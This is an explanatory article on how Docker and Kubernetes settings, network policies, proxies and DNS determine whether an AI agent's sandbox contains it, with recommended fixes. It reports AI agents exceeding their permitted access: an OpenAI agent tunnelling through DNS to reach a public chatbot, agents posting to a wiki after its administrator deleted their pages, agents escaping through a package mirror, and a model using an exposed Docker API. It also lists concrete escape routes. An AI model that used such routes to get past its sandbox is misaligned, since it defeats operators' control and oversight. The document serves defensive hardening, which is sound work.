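# Container and Kubernetes misconfiguration and the containment of AI models

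## What separates an AI model's container from the machine and network around it?

An AI agent is a language model in a program loop that lets it run commands and use tools. A coding agent, for instance, reads and edits a project's files, installs packages and runs tests, choosing each step after reading the output of the last. Its operator cannot list those commands beforehand, so the usual precaution is to run them in a sandbox, an environment intended to confine what they can affect. The sandbox is very often a container, which is a group of processes with a restricted view of the machine they run on. That machine, physical or virtual, is the host. The *Application Container Security Guide* from NIST, the US standards institute, describes containers as "a form of operating system virtualization combined with application software packaging".

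A container engine, of which Docker is the best known, starts containers on one host. Kubernetes does the same across a cluster of machines. Both have many settings, some of which let processes inside a container read the host's files, contact other machines or use the internet, even if the operator didn't mean to allow it. Gaining access to the host from inside a container is called a container escape, and a setting alone can be enough to make one possible.

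### The model and its commands run in different places

The model itself normally runs outside the container. Its weights, the numbers that training produces, are stored on servers built to run large models, often at another company. The agent program, which developers call the harness, sits between those servers and the container. It sends the conversation to the model and gets text back. When that text contains a tool call, a structured request to run a command or a function, the harness has the command run in the container and adds the output to the conversation.

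OpenAI's developer guide *Sandbox Agents* distinguishes the "harness" from "compute". The harness holds the agent loop, the calls to the model, the approvals and the record of the run, while compute is where files change and commands execute. According to OpenAI's companion guide *Architecture*, compute can be a remote sandbox, a laptop or a Docker container, and an agent that only answers questions or calls outside services doesn't need it. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, built the same division into Inspect, its open-source testing framework. Inspect runs outside the sandbox and sends commands into it, as described in UK AISI's *The Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit*.

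When an agent breaks out of its container, its commands can read or change things on the host, but its weights remain on the servers that run the model, which it would have to attack separately. If the operator runs a downloadable model on the same host as the container, however, an escape may also expose the weights file.

Credentials are a more common worry than weights. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design that put the session log, the harness and the sandbox in a single container, so code that Claude wrote ran next to the access tokens. A prompt injection (hostile instructions planted in text that the agent reads) only had to get Claude to read its own environment. Whoever obtained the tokens could then start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work, all without access to the model's weights. Anthropic's engineers considered issuing narrower tokens, but thought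 this relied on an assumption about what Claude could not do with them, which was likely to become outdated. Instead, they moved the harness out of the container and kept the tokens where the sandbox could not reach them. For custom tools, a proxy outside the sandbox fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call itself.

OpenAI's *The next evolution of the Agents SDK* gives the same advice, on the assumption that someone will attempt prompt injection and data theft. Not everyone follows it, and OpenAI grants that running the harness inside the sandbox can be convenient for prototypes, though this puts the orchestration and the model's commands within the same boundary.

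A container restricts only the code that runs inside it, and some of an agent's tools run at least partly outside. UK AISI's *Sandboxing*, the Inspect manual's chapter on the subject, gives the example of a small tool that lists files. The tool's own code runs in the main evaluation process, on the operator's side, and only the listing command it requests runs in the container. The protections described below therefore do not cover the tool's own code, even if it is carelessly written.

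### What Linux builds a container from

On Linux, the container engine builds a container from several features of the kernel, the core of the operating system, which controls files, memory, devices and network. Each feature limits something different.

Linux namespaces give a group of processes its own view of a resource. Debian's manual page lists eight types, which cover mount points, process IDs, the network, user and group IDs, the hostname, communication between processes, the root directory of control groups, and two of the system's clocks. A container with its own mount namespace has its own directory tree, so the same path can lead to one file inside the container and another on the host. With its own process namespace, it has a process list that omits the host's programs. The network namespace gives it separate interfaces, addresses and ports, but these still connect it to other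 machines. Docker compares the containers on one host to physical machines plugged into a common Ethernet switch, which can contact each other and outside hosts unless someone restricts them.

The user namespace can map root, the administrator account, inside a container to an ordinary user outside it. Docker supports this mapping but leaves it off by default, so a process running as root in a standard Docker container has the same user ID as root on the host. Other mechanisms have to limit its privileges.

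The most important of these is the set of Linux capabilities, which divide the administrator's powers into parts that can be granted separately. For example, one capability allows loading kernel modules, and another allows changing the system clock. Docker starts containers with only a short list of capabilities, so root in the container cannot, for example, load a kernel module. Docker advises users to also remove every capability that their processes do not need.

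Control groups limit how much memory, processor time and disk traffic a container can use. They stop one container from using up the host's resources, which matters when an agent launches a runaway job. Docker points out that they do not prevent one container from accessing another's data.

A program makes a system call when it needs the kernel to do something for it, such as open a file, send a packet or start another process. The kernel's system-call filter, seccomp, allows some calls and blocks others. Docker's default profile blocks around 44 of more than 300 calls, which Docker rates as "moderately protective". A stricter filter would break more programs. Kubernetes' *Linux kernel security constraints for Pods and containers* warns that attackers can still exploit kernel bugs through the calls a filter allows.

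The last layer is mandatory access control, a second set of rules that applies on top of ordinary file permissions. Linux distributions usually include either AppArmor, which ties its rules to file paths, or SELinux, which ties them to labels on files and processes. An SELinux policy can bar a container from files outside its own filesystem, which is useful when another layer has failed.

### One kernel under every container

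All five mechanisms are part of the host's kernel, which every container on the host shares. A container's image includes programs and libraries that make the container look like a separate machine, but it doesn't include a kernel. O'Reilly's *Docker security* calls the shared kernel "a single point of failure" because a flaw in it could let a process break out of its container and take over the whole system. A virtual machine, by contrast, runs its own kernel.

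Docker's list of blocked system calls shows how incomplete the partition is. The kernel's store of keys, the keyring, has no namespace, and neither does the date and time of day (the time namespace covers only the clocks that count from startup). A container with access to these would be using the host's own keyring and clock, so Docker blocks the calls that use the keyring or change the time. It also blocks io_uring, a fast interface for input and output, because attackers can use vulnerabilities in it to break out of containers. Those vulnerabilities were in kernel code that any process could call, even with the namespaces intact.

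### One file read, step by step

Suppose an agent wants to read a file of results in the directory /data.

1. The model produces a tool call that names the file. So far this is only text.
2. The harness, outside the container, turns the text into a command and passes it to the engine. In the test set-up of Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*, this step uses Docker's standard function for running a command in an existing container.
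3. The engine starts a process inside the container's namespaces, with the container's capabilities and its system-call filter.
4. The process asks the kernel to open the file. The filter checks the call and lets it through, as any workable filter must, because programs open files constantly.
5. The kernel looks up the path in the container's own directory tree, then compares the file's permissions with the process's user and capabilities, and applies any AppArmor or SELinux rule.
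6. The kernel returns the contents. The engine hands them to the harness, and the model receives them as text.

Step 5 determines the outcome, and it depends heavily on configuration. If the operator has attached a host directory at /data, the path leads to the host's disk. The kernel returns the file as part of its normal operation, and no error appears in the logs. File permissions may still block the read, but they do little to stop root. UK AISI notes that root in the container can normally read even files whose permissions allow nobody to read them.

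### What Kubernetes adds

Kubernetes adds a layer of management over these kernel mechanisms. Its smallest unit is the pod, one or more containers that share a network address. Pods run on nodes, the machines of the cluster. To start a pod, a user or program sends a description of it to the Kubernetes API server, the central service through which everything in the cluster can be read or changed. Kubernetes then assigns the pod to a node. A program on that node called the kubelet picks up the assignment and instructs the container runtime, such as containerd or CRI-O, to start the containers. The runtime has the node's kernel set up the namespaces, control groups and other mechanisms. The operator chooses many of the restrictions in a part of the pod's description called the security context.

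A Kubernetes namespace groups objects in the cluster under a name so that administrators can attach permissions and quotas to the group. It is unrelated to Linux namespaces and does not isolate pods from each other in a node's kernel.

Kubernetes surrounds the container with a pod network and a service account, neither of which a lone Docker host has. The pod network connects pods across all the nodes, and a pod can usually contact every other pod unless someone adds a network policy, a rule on which connections a pod may make or receive. The service account is the identity a pod uses to talk to the API server, and Kubernetes places a token for it inside the pod by default. Role-based access control (RBAC), the rules on which identity may do what, determines what the token allows. A shell in a pod may therefore be enough to affect the cluster without escaping to the node.

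In *Secure container access*, part of the manual for its Kubernetes service, Microsoft treats the entire cluster as the security domain, not the individual node. It also warns that Kubernetes is not completely safe for customers who are hostile to one another, and recommends physically isolated clusters for them. An operator who does not trust an agent's commands is in much the same position as a company hosting such a customer.

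### A shell by design

An AI agent starts inside its sandbox, with code execution "granted by design rather than obtained through exploitation", as Marchand and colleagues put it, so the remaining question is whether it can get out. Much advice on container security assumes an intruder who starts outside and must exploit a flaw, in a web application for example, before running any command in the container. The container is a second line of defence against that intruder, but it is the first one an agent meets.

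The attacker model assumes more access than a careful operator would grant. The agent has a shell, root inside the container for most tasks, the standard command-line tools, and a network connection to both the host and the internet, and nobody monitors it. Assuming root is still reasonable, because UK AISI tells users of Inspect not to rely on a non-root account to contain an adversarial model, which may be able to obtain root by itself.

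When UK AISI released its sandboxing toolkit, it named accidental damage to infrastructure as the primary concern and said it was also researching defences against models that deliberately attack their sandboxes. Outsiders can also use prompt injection to run commands through an agent's shell. The motive makes little difference to the configuration, since the same command reaches the same file whatever prompted it. UK AISI sorts the possible restrictions by which tools the model has, what separates it from the host, and what it can contact over the network.

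### Misconfiguration and software flaw

A shell in a container can reach more than it should because of either a misconfiguration or a software flaw. A misconfiguration is a setting that an operator chose or left at its default. The software works as intended, and the operator can fix the problem the same day by changing the setting. A software flaw is a bug, for instance in the kernel or the runtime, that the code's maintainers must patch. Until someone discovers the bug, even a diligent operator can't look it up.

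Defaults belong in the first group, and they are not always safe. Docker calls its containers "by default, quite secure", but says on the same page that the default capabilities and mounts may provide incomplete isolation, either alone or in combination with a kernel bug.

Marchand and colleagues' benchmark includes both misconfigurations and software bugs. Of its 18 tasks, four concern Kubernetes and its controls, eight the engine and runtime, and six the kernel. The engine and runtime tasks mix misconfigurations, such as a privileged container (one started with nearly all kernel restrictions switched off), with bugs in runc, the low-level program that starts containers. UK AISI's *Can AI agents escape their sandboxes?*, a summary of the work for general readers, at one point counts unpatched runtimes among the misconfigurations. This blurs the distinction, but understandably, since the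 maintainer is responsible for the bug and the operator for not installing an available fix. Inspect will not catch a missing fix, because it checks that Docker has the features Inspect needs and UK AISI leaves security updates to the user.

Good settings can block an attack on a flaw before a patch arrives. CVE-2026-31431 let a process gain privileges inside its container through the kernel's cryptographic interface, and Docker changed its default filter to refuse the kind of connection that the attack needs. An operator who has switched that filter off, perhaps to get a program to run, loses this protection, and on an unpatched host the agent can reach the flaw from its shell.

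## Which container settings give a model access to the host's files?

Most settings that open the host's files to a container exist for ordinary tasks that the default restrictions hinder, such as building an image, collecting logs, debugging a process or sharing a code folder. From its first command, an agent can use whatever such a setting exposes. Marchand and colleagues list privileged containers, writable host directories and an exposed Docker engine among the routes by which large models reliably escape.

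### Host directories inside the container

A bind mount makes a file or directory on the host appear inside a container. In Kubernetes, a hostPath volume similarly places a directory from the node inside a pod. Docker's *Bind mounts* lists sharing source code between a developer's machine and a container as a typical use, and Kubernetes' *Volumes* gives the example of a log collector that reads the node's /var/log.

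At the path of a bind mount, the container uses the host's files instead of its own. Docker makes bind mounts writable unless the operator adds the read-only option, so a process in the container can create, change or delete host files, including system files if the mount covers them. Mounting only a project folder still carries some risk. If an agent edits a build script there and the developer later runs the script outside the container, the agent's code runs on the host with the developer's permissions.

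Often the agent doesn't need the developer's own copy of the project. The operator can put another copy in a Docker volume, a directory inside Docker's own storage area. In Kubernetes, temporary work can go in an emptyDir, a volume that starts empty and is deleted with the pod. A preparatory container can clone the repository into it before the agent starts. For files that must outlast the pod, Kubernetes recommends a local PersistentVolume, a storage object that an administrator defines separately from the pod. Some clusters instead limit pods to approved host directories, but Kubernetes warns that this works only if the mounts are also read-only, because a container with write access may be able to get around the limit.

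### What a read-only mount still gives away

A read-only mount stops a process from changing the host's files, but an agent can still read an SSH key or a cloud token and use it elsewhere. If a command prints a secret, the secret also enters the conversation, which is sent to the company that runs the model and saved in the session log. On a Kubernetes node, the exposed files may include the kubelet's credentials, which an agent can use against other parts of the cluster.

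Programs talk to each other through sockets, which appear in the directory tree like files. A process can't delete or replace a socket on a read-only mount, but it can still connect to the socket and send commands. Kubernetes therefore warns about exposing the container runtime's socket through any mount, whether read-only or writable.

A read-only mount may not protect everything below the mounted directory. For example, if a node has a writable network drive attached under /mnt and a pod mounts /mnt with the usual read-only option, the kernel rejects writes to /mnt itself but accepts writes to the network drive (Kubernetes, 2024). Kubernetes 1.30 added an option, recursiveReadOnly, that makes such nested mounts read-only too. Docker tries to do this automatically, but on Linux kernels before 5.12 it leaves nested mounts writable and reports no error. An operator who sets bind-recursive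 to readonly gets an error instead. Docker also ignores the short read-only flag on bind mounts for services, the containers that its built-in cluster mode manages.

### The engine socket

Docker's engine receives commands through a socket, normally /var/run/docker.sock. Developers mount it into a container so that programs inside can build images or start a database for a test run. TechTarget's *Get informed of the risks associated with dockersock* explains that a container with this access can start and stop other containers, create images and write to the host's filesystem.

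An agent with access to the Docker socket has, in practice, root access to the host, unless the operator has chosen Docker's rootless mode. The socket lets the agent control the Docker engine, which runs on the host as root and starts whatever container a client describes. The description can attach any host directory, including the root directory, and Docker does not limit the new container's access to it. The agent can therefore have the engine start a second container with the host's whole disk attached. Removing all capabilities from the agent's own container and applying a strict system-call filter does not prevent this, because those measures restrict only the processes inside that container, and the engine runs outside it. Docker says that only trusted users should control the engine.

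A filter in front of the socket can help, but it has to check every parameter, because only the parameters distinguish a request for a harmless container from a request for one with access to the host's disk. Docker gives a similar warning about web servers that start containers for their users.

It is safer to leave the socket out and provide a build service. This program runs outside the container, accepts source code and returns an image, using options the operator has fixed. It needs its own sandbox, because a build runs commands and the agent may write the build instructions. If the agent has to start containers itself, the operator can give it a separate engine in a virtual machine that holds nothing else of value. Rootless mode is a weaker alternative, in which the engine has only the powers of the account that runs it. If that is the developer's everyday account, the agent can still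 reach the developer's files.

Other engines and runtimes have sockets too. The training site iximiuz Labs points out that containerd, which Docker uses to run containers, usually keeps its socket under /run. Docker's socket is in the same directory, so mounting all of /run exposes both.

### An engine API open to the network

The engine can also accept commands on a network port, so that a build server or management tool can control it from another machine. Tenable's *2.7 Ensure TLS authentication for Docker daemon is configured*, a check for auditors, warns that anyone who can reach such a port could have full access to the engine and so to the host. The container's network namespace doesn't stop it from connecting to the host. A review of the container's mounts would not find the problem, because this access doesn't require a mount.

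Docker notes that a firewall may block other machines from the Docker API while containers on the same host can still reach it. OpenAI's o1 model used an exposed Docker API during a test in 2024.

Datadog, a monitoring company, confirms that the engine listens only on its local socket by default. Restoring that default is the simplest fix. If remote control is necessary, the engine should require TLS with client certificates, so that it accepts commands only from programs holding a certificate signed by its own certificate authority. The operator must then keep those certificates out of the agent's container. SSH, the usual protocol for remote logins, is an alternative to TLS.

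According to Docker's list of deprecated features, the engine has refused to start since version 27 if the operator allows remote connections with TLS turned off. It still allows connections without TLS on the host's loopback address, which a container can reach if it shares the host's network.

### Privileged mode

Privileged mode gives a container every Linux capability and access to the host's devices, and it switches off the system-call filter and the AppArmor or SELinux rules. People use it to run a container engine inside a container, to work with hardware, or to debug a problem when they can't tell which restriction is causing it. The container still has its own process list and directory tree, so it can look ordinary from inside. But those devices include the host's disks, so root in the container can access the files on them without a bind mount.

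Usually the program needs only one or two of these powers, so the operator can pass in a single device or add a single capability and leave everything else restricted. Using a build service for image builds removes the need for any of them. Some network tools need administrator powers over their own interfaces, which in the past could mean running a fully privileged container. According to the announcement of Kubernetes version 1.36 (Kubernetes, 2026), a pod with its own user namespace can now have those powers over its own network without affecting the host's.

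### Powerful capabilities

Adding a single capability is safer than privileged mode only if the capability is narrow. Docker doesn't grant the three below by default, so a container has one only if an operator added it or someone copied a template that includes it.

SYS_MODULE lets a process load kernel modules. Installers for drivers and network plug-ins use it. A module runs inside the shared kernel, where no container restrictions apply, so this capability removes the container boundary completely. The administrator should instead load the module on the host beforehand.

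SYS_ADMIN covers a wide mix of administrative operations, including mounting filesystems. Image builders and programs that attach network drives sometimes request it. A process that has it can start to change the view of the filesystem that was meant to confine it. For a network drive, the host can attach the drive instead and pass only the resulting directory into the container.

DAC_READ_SEARCH lets a process ignore read permissions on files and directories, which is useful for backup programs. It also lets a process open a file by an internal identifier instead of a path, which can give it access to host files outside the container's directory tree. It is better to run a backup program on the host, or in a separate container that can read only the data it has to save.

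If an operator follows Docker's advice and removes every capability that seems unnecessary, some package installations will fail at first, and the operator will have to find out which capability to add back. Installing the packages when building the image avoids much of this problem.

### The host's process list

The pid=host option in Docker and the hostPID setting in Kubernetes let a container share the host's process namespace. Monitoring agents and debugging tools use this setting because they have to observe every process on the machine.

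A coding agent with the same view can read the command line of each host process, which sometimes contains passwords. Depending on which user it runs as and what other restrictions apply, it may also be able to stop host processes. If it also has the capability to trace programs, it can inspect their memory and reach files through them. Docker groups this option with privileged mode and added capabilities as settings that give a container elevated powers.

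An agent should keep the default setting, a separate process namespace. Operators can monitor the agent from the host, where its processes are visible. If a debugging tool needs to see those processes, Kubernetes can share a process namespace among the containers in one pod without sharing the node's.

### Root and user namespaces

Many images run as root because package installers usually need root access. Unless a user namespace maps the container's root to an ordinary user on the host, a process that gets past the other isolation layers has root's user ID on the host.

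The kernel stores the mapping as three numbers. For example:

`0 100000 65536`

The three numbers in the user namespace mapping `0 100000 65536` are the first user ID inside the container, the first matching ID on the host, and how many IDs the mapping covers. Each host ID is the container ID plus 100000. Root in the container, user 0, is therefore user 100000 on the host, where it has no special rights. User 1000 becomes 101000, and the last ID, 65535, becomes 165535. If a process running as container root escapes through a flaw and tries to read a file that only host root may read, the kernel denies access because the process's user ID on the host is 100000, not 0.

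Kubernetes' *User Namespaces* says the first host ID must be a multiple of 65536, so 100000 would not work in Kubernetes. The sample output in Kubernetes' *Use a User Namespace With a Pod* maps container user 0 to host user 833617920, which is 12720 times 65536. Each pod that uses the feature gets a different range of host IDs on its node, so a process that escapes from one of these pods doesn't share a user ID with the others.

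A user namespace also limits capabilities, so SYS_MODULE has no effect and SYS_ADMIN applies only inside the namespace. Kubernetes does not let a pod with a user namespace share the host's process list or network, both of which are dangerous settings.

User namespaces became stable in Kubernetes 1.36 in April 2026 and remain stable in 1.37, the current release, published on 26 August 2026. The feature is on by default, but a pod uses it only if the pod's description sets hostUsers to false. Otherwise, root in the pod is still root on the node. In practice, the node needs Linux 6.3 or later and a recent runtime, such as containerd 2.0. Pods that use NFS, a common type of network drive, cannot have a user namespace yet.

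With a user namespace enabled, container root can still read and change root's files in a mounted host directory. Kubernetes translates user IDs when it mounts volumes, including hostPath volumes, so files keep their normal owners inside the pod. The 1.36 announcement lists a misconfigured mount among the ways container root can become host root, which could lead readers to think wrongly that the new setting prevents this access.

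User namespaces protect against only some kernel flaws. They help if the attack depends on being root on the host, but not if the bug gives an attacker control of the kernel, because the kernel enforces the user ID mapping. Kubernetes (2025) refers to a demonstration in which user namespaces mitigated CVE-2022-0492, a flaw in the kernel's control groups. The caution in Kubernetes (2026), which announces a version 1.37 feature, that they are not effective against vulnerabilities in the kernel itself is therefore a little too sweeping.

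### A coding agent with a home folder and an engine socket

Suppose a developer wants an agent to build and test a web application on her Linux workstation. She mounts her home folder so that the agent can find the code, and the engine socket so that it can build images. The container runs as root and otherwise has Docker's default settings. The agent can now:

- read her SSH keys, cloud credentials, package-registry tokens, shell history and all her other projects
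- change her source code and the start-up files of her shell, which run under her account when she next opens a terminal
- use the engine to read and change any other file on the workstation, including other people's
- stop or delete other containers, read their stored data, and start new ones with any of the settings described above

If she made the home folder read-only, the agent could still read her keys. It could also change the folder by using the engine to start another container with the same folder attached as writable.

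On a Mac or Windows machine, Docker Desktop runs containers inside a Linux virtual machine. An agent that controls the Docker engine therefore controls that virtual machine and can reach any host folders that the file-sharing settings allow. If those settings include the user's home folder, any keys stored there are exposed, just as they are on Linux.

The agent needs the code of one project, a way to build it, and somewhere to test it. She can provide all of that without either mount:

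1. She clones the repository into a Docker volume and checks the clone, including its history, for passwords and tokens. The rest of her home folder stays outside.
2. She removes the socket. The harness sends the source code to a build service in a virtual machine without credentials, and the agent gets back an image or an error log.
3. The harness starts the test database in a separate container before the session, and the agent connects to it over a private network.
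4. The agent's container runs as an ordinary user with no added capabilities and with the default system-call filter. She also switches on Docker's user-namespace mapping, in case a process in the container becomes root.
5. The agent returns its changes as a patch. She reads it before she runs any of the code on her workstation, and the harness submits it with a token that the container never holds.

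The agent can still damage the clone or write bad code, so she reads the patch. The new arrangement is also less convenient. She has to copy unfinished work into the volume herself, and the first builds will be slow because the build service starts with an empty cache.

If testing requires a Kubernetes cluster, the Kubernetes project suggests creating a separate local user account for the agent and the cluster. The node's own programs, such as the kubelet and the container runtime, then run without root on the host, a feature that reached beta in version 1.37. This limits the damage from flaws in those programs to the separate account. Upgrading doesn't make an existing cluster run this way, so the developer has to start a new one in a user namespace, for instance with kind, a tool for running small test clusters.

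| Setting | What it exposes | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Engine socket inside the container | The whole host, through containers that the engine starts as root | Leave it out; use a build service, or a separate engine in a virtual machine |
| Engine API on the network without authentication | The whole host, from any container or machine that can reach the port | Listen only on the local socket; otherwise require client certificates or SSH |
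| Privileged mode | The host's devices, including its disks, and nearly all kernel operations | Add only the device or capability that the task needs |
| Host directory (bind mount or hostPath) | Every file below it, including secrets and sockets even if read-only | Use a copy in a volume or emptyDir; if a mount is unavoidable, make it narrow and recursively read-only |
| SYS_ADMIN, SYS_MODULE or DAC_READ_SEARCH | Mount operations, the kernel itself, or files regardless of read permissions | Remove all capabilities and add back narrow ones; do the privileged work on the host |
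| Host process namespace | Host processes and their command lines; with tracing rights, their memory and files | Keep the separate namespace; monitor from the host |
| Root without a user namespace | The host administrator's identity if another layer fails | Run as an ordinary user; set hostUsers to false in Kubernetes or switch on Docker's mapping |

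## How can a container that is meant to be offline still reach a network?

Removing a container's host mounts and extra privileges doesn't restrict its network access, which Kubernetes leaves open by default. According to Kubernetes' *Network Policies*, a pod can connect to any destination and accept connections from any source until a network policy applies to it. An agent in a new cluster can therefore contact every other pod and, if the nodes have internet access, servers on the internet.

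Writing a policy may not change this. The network plug-in, the software that connects the pods, has to enforce the policy, and some plug-ins can't. The API server still stores the policy, but it has no effect. According to Virtuozzo's *Using network policies in Kubernetes*, the manual of a commercial cloud platform, the platform's default plug-in up to Kubernetes 1.29 was Flannel, which did not support network policies there. Reading the policy back from the cluster would not reveal the problem, so the operator has to try a forbidden connection from inside a pod.

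### How policies combine

A network policy selects pods by their labels and applies to ingress (incoming connections), egress (outgoing connections) or both. Once any policy selects a pod for egress, the pod can open only connections that a policy allows. The same rule applies separately to ingress.

A default-deny policy selects every pod in a Kubernetes namespace and allows no traffic in the directions it covers. If it covers only ingress, other pods can't contact the agent, but the agent can still contact the internet. This is easy to do by accident, because if a policy doesn't list its types, Kubernetes always applies it to ingress and adds egress only if the policy contains egress rules. Such a policy with no rules looks like a complete ban but leaves every outgoing connection open.

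Kubernetes network policies can allow connections but have no rules to deny them. If one policy lets a pod reach a package mirror and another lets it reach the whole internet, the pod can reach the whole internet, regardless of which policy was created first. A single allow-all policy left over from debugging therefore overrides every stricter policy on the same pod. Both the sender's egress rules and the receiver's ingress rules must permit a connection between two pods. Kubernetes also has no built-in default-deny for the whole cluster, so every new namespace allows all traffic unless the operator's tools add a policy to it.

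### Filtering by name

For destinations outside the cluster, a network policy accepts only IP address ranges and ports, so it cannot specify a single website. Many unrelated sites can share one address at a large hosting company, and a site's addresses change. A narrow range stops working when the site changes to an address outside it, and a range wide enough to prevent this also lets the container reach other sites.

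A filter can check the name instead. Tuttle (2026), in *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox*, describes how the hosting company Vercel does this in Vercel Sandbox, its service for running untrusted code in microVMs (small virtual machines, each with its own kernel):

1. A program in the sandbox opens a connection. The host redirects it to a firewall outside the microVM, where the agent can't change the rules.
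2. The firewall reads the start of the TLS handshake, the exchange that sets up an encrypted connection. At this point the program names the site it wants, unencrypted.
3. The firewall compares the name with the permitted domains and the address with the permitted and forbidden ranges.
4. If both checks pass, the firewall connects to the site and forwards the encrypted traffic without reading it.

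Because the traffic is encrypted, the firewall can't see which page the program requests or what it uploads. Permission to use a code-hosting site therefore covers every repository there, including an attacker's. To distinguish between repositories, the firewall has to decrypt the traffic. Vercel's firewall can do this for chosen domains, using a certificate authority unique to the sandbox. It can then check the path of each request or add a credential to it.

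Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a proxy that, like Anthropic's, keeps tokens out of the sandbox. It can also attach a different token for each sandbox. The protection fails if the proxy sends tokens to the wrong destination. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* reports such a flaw in Docker Sandboxes, Docker's microVM product for coding agents. After a change to a third-party agent kit, the product could disclose API keys to destinations that the developer had never approved. Docker fixed the flaw in version 0.55.0.

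### Traffic that goes around the filter

Developers often direct programs to a proxy through environment variables such as HTTPS_PROXY. Some programs ignore these variables, and an agent with a shell can delete them. If the direct route is still open, the proxy filters traffic only from programs that use it. To filter all traffic, the network has to block every outgoing connection except the one to the proxy, or redirect traffic regardless of the program's settings, as Vercel's firewall does.

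Host networking is a bigger gap. The hostNetwork setting in Kubernetes, like the host network mode in Docker, puts a container in the host's network namespace. Monitoring and network tools use it because they need to see the machine's traffic. A pod with this setting has the node's address, and most network plug-ins can't distinguish its connections from the node's, so policies that select the pod don't restrict it. The pod can also reach services that listen only on the node's loopback address, which may include Docker's engine API. The setting should be off for an agent's pod, and admission control (the check that accepts, changes or refuses a request to create something in a cluster) can refuse pods that use it.

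IPv6, the newer system of internet addresses, often runs alongside the older IPv4 and needs its own firewall rules. On Linux, the iptables command filters only IPv4, and ip6tables filters IPv6. An operator who blocks outgoing traffic with iptables alone may leave the container able to reach the same servers over IPv6. A default-deny network policy doesn't list addresses, so it should cover both versions, provided the network plug-in enforces it for both. If nothing in the sandbox needs IPv6, switching it off there is simplest. Otherwise, the operator should write and test rules for each version.

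Some filters fail on unusual input. Tuttle mentions a product that allows everything when its allowlist is empty, and a hostname that the policy check and the proxy parse differently.

### Name lookups as a channel

To connect to a site by name, a program first looks up the site's address through a Domain Name System (DNS) resolver. If the resolver doesn't have the address, it queries a server responsible for that domain. The domain's owner can run that server, read the names in the queries and choose the replies. A program can therefore send data out as part of a name and receive data in the reply, without connecting to an outside machine itself.

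Docker Sandboxes restricted web traffic to an allowlist, but its DNS server forwarded lookups for any name, according to the OSV vulnerability record *Docker Sandboxes network egress allowlist bypass via unfiltered DNS resolution* (2026). The Hacker News' *AI Flaws in Amazon Bedrock, LangSmith, and SGLang Enable Data Exfiltration* (2026) reports that the security company BeyondTrust found the same problem in the code interpreter of Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a service for running agents' code. The interpreter's sandbox mode let DNS queries out despite a setting of "no network access". Amazon called this intended functionality. It advised customers who want complete isolation to add a DNS firewall and use VPC mode, which places the interpreter in a private network under their own rules.

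An OpenAI agent used DNS to reach the internet on 20 September 2026, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Its training task was to identify the author of a blog post using only a stored copy of the web. When its searches failed, the agent tried to contact a public chatbot, but the web proxy blocked the request. It then discovered that the environment's DNS resolver could reach the public internet, and used a public domain service to send questions to a chatbot. After a successful test question, it sent 18 more. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and OpenAI stopped it manually about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged the alert.

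The web proxy had worked correctly throughout, but nobody had applied its restrictions to the resolver. OpenAI has since added blocks at two independent layers, either of which would have prevented the access, and restricted lookups to a short list of domains and record types.

In Kubernetes, a default-deny egress policy also blocks DNS. Programs then can't look up the addresses of even permitted servers, so operators usually add a rule that allows traffic to the cluster's DNS service. If that service forwards outside names to a public resolver, the agent can again send data out through DNS queries. The agent therefore needs a resolver that answers only for approved names. A pod that uses just one or two servers can do without DNS, because the hostAliases setting adds their names and fixed addresses to the pod's hosts file.

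### Permitted services

Agents often need software packages. Containers can get these without contacting the internet by using a package mirror, an internal server that fetches and stores packages, but the mirror itself usually has internet access. If a bug or a badly restricted feature lets an agent make the mirror fetch an address the agent chooses, the agent has internet access too. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents getting out this way.

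People who write allowlists usually consider what data could leave through each entry. GitLab's *A sandbox is only as closed as what an AI agent can* (2026) argues that they should also consider what each destination can itself reach, because an agent that takes over a permitted service gets that service's connections. For example, if the only entry on an allowlist is a mirror that can contact any website and the company's source-code server, an agent that controls the mirror can reach both.

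The same applies to internal services that people don't usually think of as routes to the internet. A build server, a log collector or the cloud provider's metadata service may accept connections from the whole private network. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that having no direct internet access was not enough to contain agents that could reach and exploit shared services, cloud infrastructure and private links that led outside. GitLab advises operators to protect an internal service as if it faced the internet whenever an untrusted workload can contact it.

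A container may also be able to send data out through a web cache, which serves stored pages or fetches new ones. Operators may intend the cache only for reading, but even a request for a page carries whatever text the client puts in the address, and a website can act on any request it receives. eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents in an environment meant to allow only reading wrote to a small programming wiki, used it as a message board, and kept posting after its administrator began deleting the pages. A cache that serves only pages saved beforehand would not pass such requests on.

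An approved server can also relay data without anyone taking it over. In October 2026 the security start-up AIR published a flaw in Vercel Sandbox involving checks of digital certificates, the files that servers use to verify identities. *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape* (Smalley, 2026) describes how an agent could send a specially made certificate to an approved server, which would then contact an attacker's server and pass information to it. The sandbox itself would connect only to a permitted destination, so its firewall would not block the connection.

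AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said Vercel told AIR it needed time to find a patch because it was not yet clear how to make one. Vercel did not immediately respond to Smalley's request for comment. AIR had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw but couldn't rule it out. The forbidden connection starts at the approved server, which Vercel may not control, although Smalley describes the problem as a network filtering flaw. Until there is a fix, operators can reduce their exposure by approving fewer servers, preferably ones whose outgoing connections they can restrict.

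### Doing without the connection

The harness calls the model from outside the container, so the container doesn't need a route to the model's provider. Most of the container's other needs are predictable, so the operator can install the usual compilers, libraries and test tools when building the image, before any agent runs. A read-only volume can hold copies of approved versions of other packages for the package manager to install. The agent then can't add a library that nobody anticipated, and someone has to keep the copies up to date. For many coding tasks, these drawbacks are minor compared with the benefit of having no network.

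Cloudflare and Vercel also let operators keep the network open for package downloads during setup and close it before the agent starts. This is harder within one Kubernetes pod, because a network policy applies to the whole pod. If a preparatory container needs network access to clone a repository, the agent gets the same access. Changing the policy between the two steps may not help, because some network plug-ins leave existing connections open when the rules change. It is safer to run the setup in a separate pod, save the result on a volume, and start the agent in a new pod that never had network access.

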